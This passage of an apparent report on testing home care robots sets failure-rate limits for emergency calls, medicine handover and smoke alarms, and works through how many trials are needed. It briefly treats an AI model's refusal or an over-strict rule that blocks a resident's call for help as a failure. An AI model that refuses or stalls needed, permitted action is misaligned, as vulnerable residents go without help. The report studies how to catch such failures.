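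Residents can also state their preferences when the robot is installed, such as that it should phone a daughter before an ambulance. These preferences would help a person judge what is in the resident's best interests, although residents can't anticipate every emergency.

These laws were written with human carers in mind, and it is unclear whether a robot that asks two questions and gets no answer would have taken "reasonable steps". The company or care provider responsible for the robot should get legal advice on this before a trial.

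### An illustrative acceptance test

The test below is this report's own illustration and does not come from any standard. Its limits are examples for developers, residents and regulators to debate.

First, the developers list the required actions. Each action has one limit on how often the robot may fail to do it in time and another on how often it may act wrongly.

| Required action | Deadline | Limit on blocked actions | Wrongful action | Limit on wrongful actions |
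|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a person on the floor who does not answer | 4 minutes | 1% | Calling an ambulance despite a clear refusal | 5% |
| Call when the smoke alarm sounds | 2 minutes | 1% | Calling after the resident has cancelled a false alarm | 10% |
| Hand over medicine, or alert a carer | 30 minutes | 5% | Handing over someone else's medicine | 0.1% |

The limit for giving someone the wrong medicine is much stricter than the limit for an unwanted ambulance visit, because the wrong medicine is harder to undo. A single accuracy score would hide this difference. It would also let a robot offset blocked calls for help by correctly leaving people alone when they don't need it.

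Second, the developers prove that the rules permit each action in its stated situation and do not permit the robot to skip it. They then check that the robot has a strategy for meeting the deadline whatever the resident does, and that its motion limits allow every position the action requires. If any check fails, the developers repair the fault before running trials, because more trials cannot fix a rule that always blocks the call.

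Third, they test the finished robot. Every missed deadline counts against the limit on blocked actions, whether the cause was a rule, a refusal by an AI model or a lack of skill, because the resident goes without help in each case. The log should still record the cause.

### How many trials are enough?

If a robot fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is

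(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developers need enough trials that a robot with a 1% failure rate would pass every one no more than 5% of the time. The minimum is 299 trials, because the chance of passing them all is then 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. With 298 trials, it is just over 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
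| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test that allows no failures will often reject a good robot. A robot that fails in 0.5% of trials is well within the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.1% would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

A reliable robot is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. The developers could run 473 trials and allow one failure, or 628 and allow two, with the same 95% confidence. The robot with a 0.1% failure rate would pass the 628-trial test about 97% of the time.

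A company has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Otherwise it could repeat the 299-trial test until its robot passed, and a robot with a 1% failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the company should find the cause, repair it and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested the robot before the repair. It should also repeat the proofs, in case the repair has blocked another required action.

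Even a 1% limit allows some missed calls. As Rachman and colleagues note, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Emergency calls are much rarer, but suppose 10,000 residents each have a robot, and once every five years each resident falls and cannot answer. That makes 2,000 such falls a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean 20 missed calls. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of those residents would have got help without a robot.

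### Testing the awkward situations

The calculation applies only to situations like the ones tested. Suppose a robot always calls for help when a person is lying in a quiet, well-lit living room, but never when the person is in a bathroom with the shower running. It would pass if all 299 trials took place in the living room. But if 20% of real falls happen in the bathroom with the shower running, the robot will fail to call for help in those 20%.

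Testing situations chosen at random from real life would reveal that fault almost at once, but could miss a rarer one. If a situation makes up 0.5% of falls, there is a 22% chance that none of 299 random trials will include it. A robot that always fails in that situation could then pass. Its overall failure rate would be within the limit, but it would fail every time for a resident who always falls that way.

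Developers should therefore divide the trials into groups and set a limit for each. For the emergency call, the groups could include:

- a person who does not answer while a television is talking
- a person who refuses at first and then stops answering
- a person who is deaf or speaks another language
- a fall that happens while the robot is carrying something or charging
- a fall just before or after the smoke alarm sounds
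- a fall during a loss of internet connection

Showing a failure rate below 1% in all six groups takes 1,794 trials without a failure, compared with 354 for a rate below 5%. A reasonable compromise might be 299 trials for each of the most dangerous groups and 59 for each of the others.

The trials also have to differ from one another, because placing the same dummy in the same spot 299 times is closer to running one trial than 299. Testers should vary the home, the lighting, the person's clothes and position, and the robot's current task. Someone other than the robot's developers should choose some of the situations, because developers tend to test the problems they have already thought of.

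### Objections to the test

Testers can check how a robot handles a rare emergency without waiting for one to happen. The limit on the failure rate applies to how the robot behaves once someone has fallen and does not answer, and testers can stage that situation as often as they like. Showing a failure rate below 0.01% would take nearly 30,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical with a physical robot. Simulation can supply thousands more trials, provided the developers check a sample against the physical robot. The main weakness of this approach is that it misses emergencies nobody has imagined, and the best protection against those is to keep reviewing blocked actions after the robot is in use.

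Residents also differ, so a robot that passes on average may fail a particular person. One resident may speak too softly for the microphone, and another may stretch on the floor every morning. In medical-device testing, FDA notes that ventilators for adults and newborns need different pass/fail criteria, even if the hardware is the same. For care robots, a short test in each home could check that the robot hears the resident, recognizes them on the floor and reaches the right contact. A dozen trials are too few to establish a 1% failure rate, but they would probably reveal a fault that occurs every time.

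People will disagree about how much worse a missed call is than a needless one. A resident who dreads hospital may judge this differently from the daughter who would find her on the floor. The best response is to check whether the disagreement changes the decision.

| How much worse a missed call is than a needless one | Call if the chance of need is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
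| 50 times | 2% |
| 200 times | 0.5% |

In the earlier example, a person who did not answer had a 57% chance of needing help. The robot should call for help in that case under every weighting in the table. The weights matter more in doubtful cases, such as a mumbled reply. Residents, families and clinicians should discuss those cases before anyone sets the limits.

The most serious objection is that some trials would be unethical. Testers cannot push frail residents to the floor, or leave an injured person there to see whether the robot calls for help. They can use actors, dummies and recordings of real falls from people who agreed to share them, with the robot connected to a test line instead of the emergency services. But actors do not fall or lose consciousness as frail people do, so success with actors is weaker evidence.

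Developers can then let the robot watch without being in charge. Residents keep their usual alarm and carers, and the robot records what it would have done. Developers then compare its record with what happened. This tests the robot on real falls, refusals and confusion without making anyone depend on it before it is proven. The method is slow, because one home may go years without a serious fall, and a silent robot cannot show how residents would respond to its questions. Developers could later let the robot speak and make calls while the usual alarm stays in place, so that residents can still get help if the robot blocks their call.
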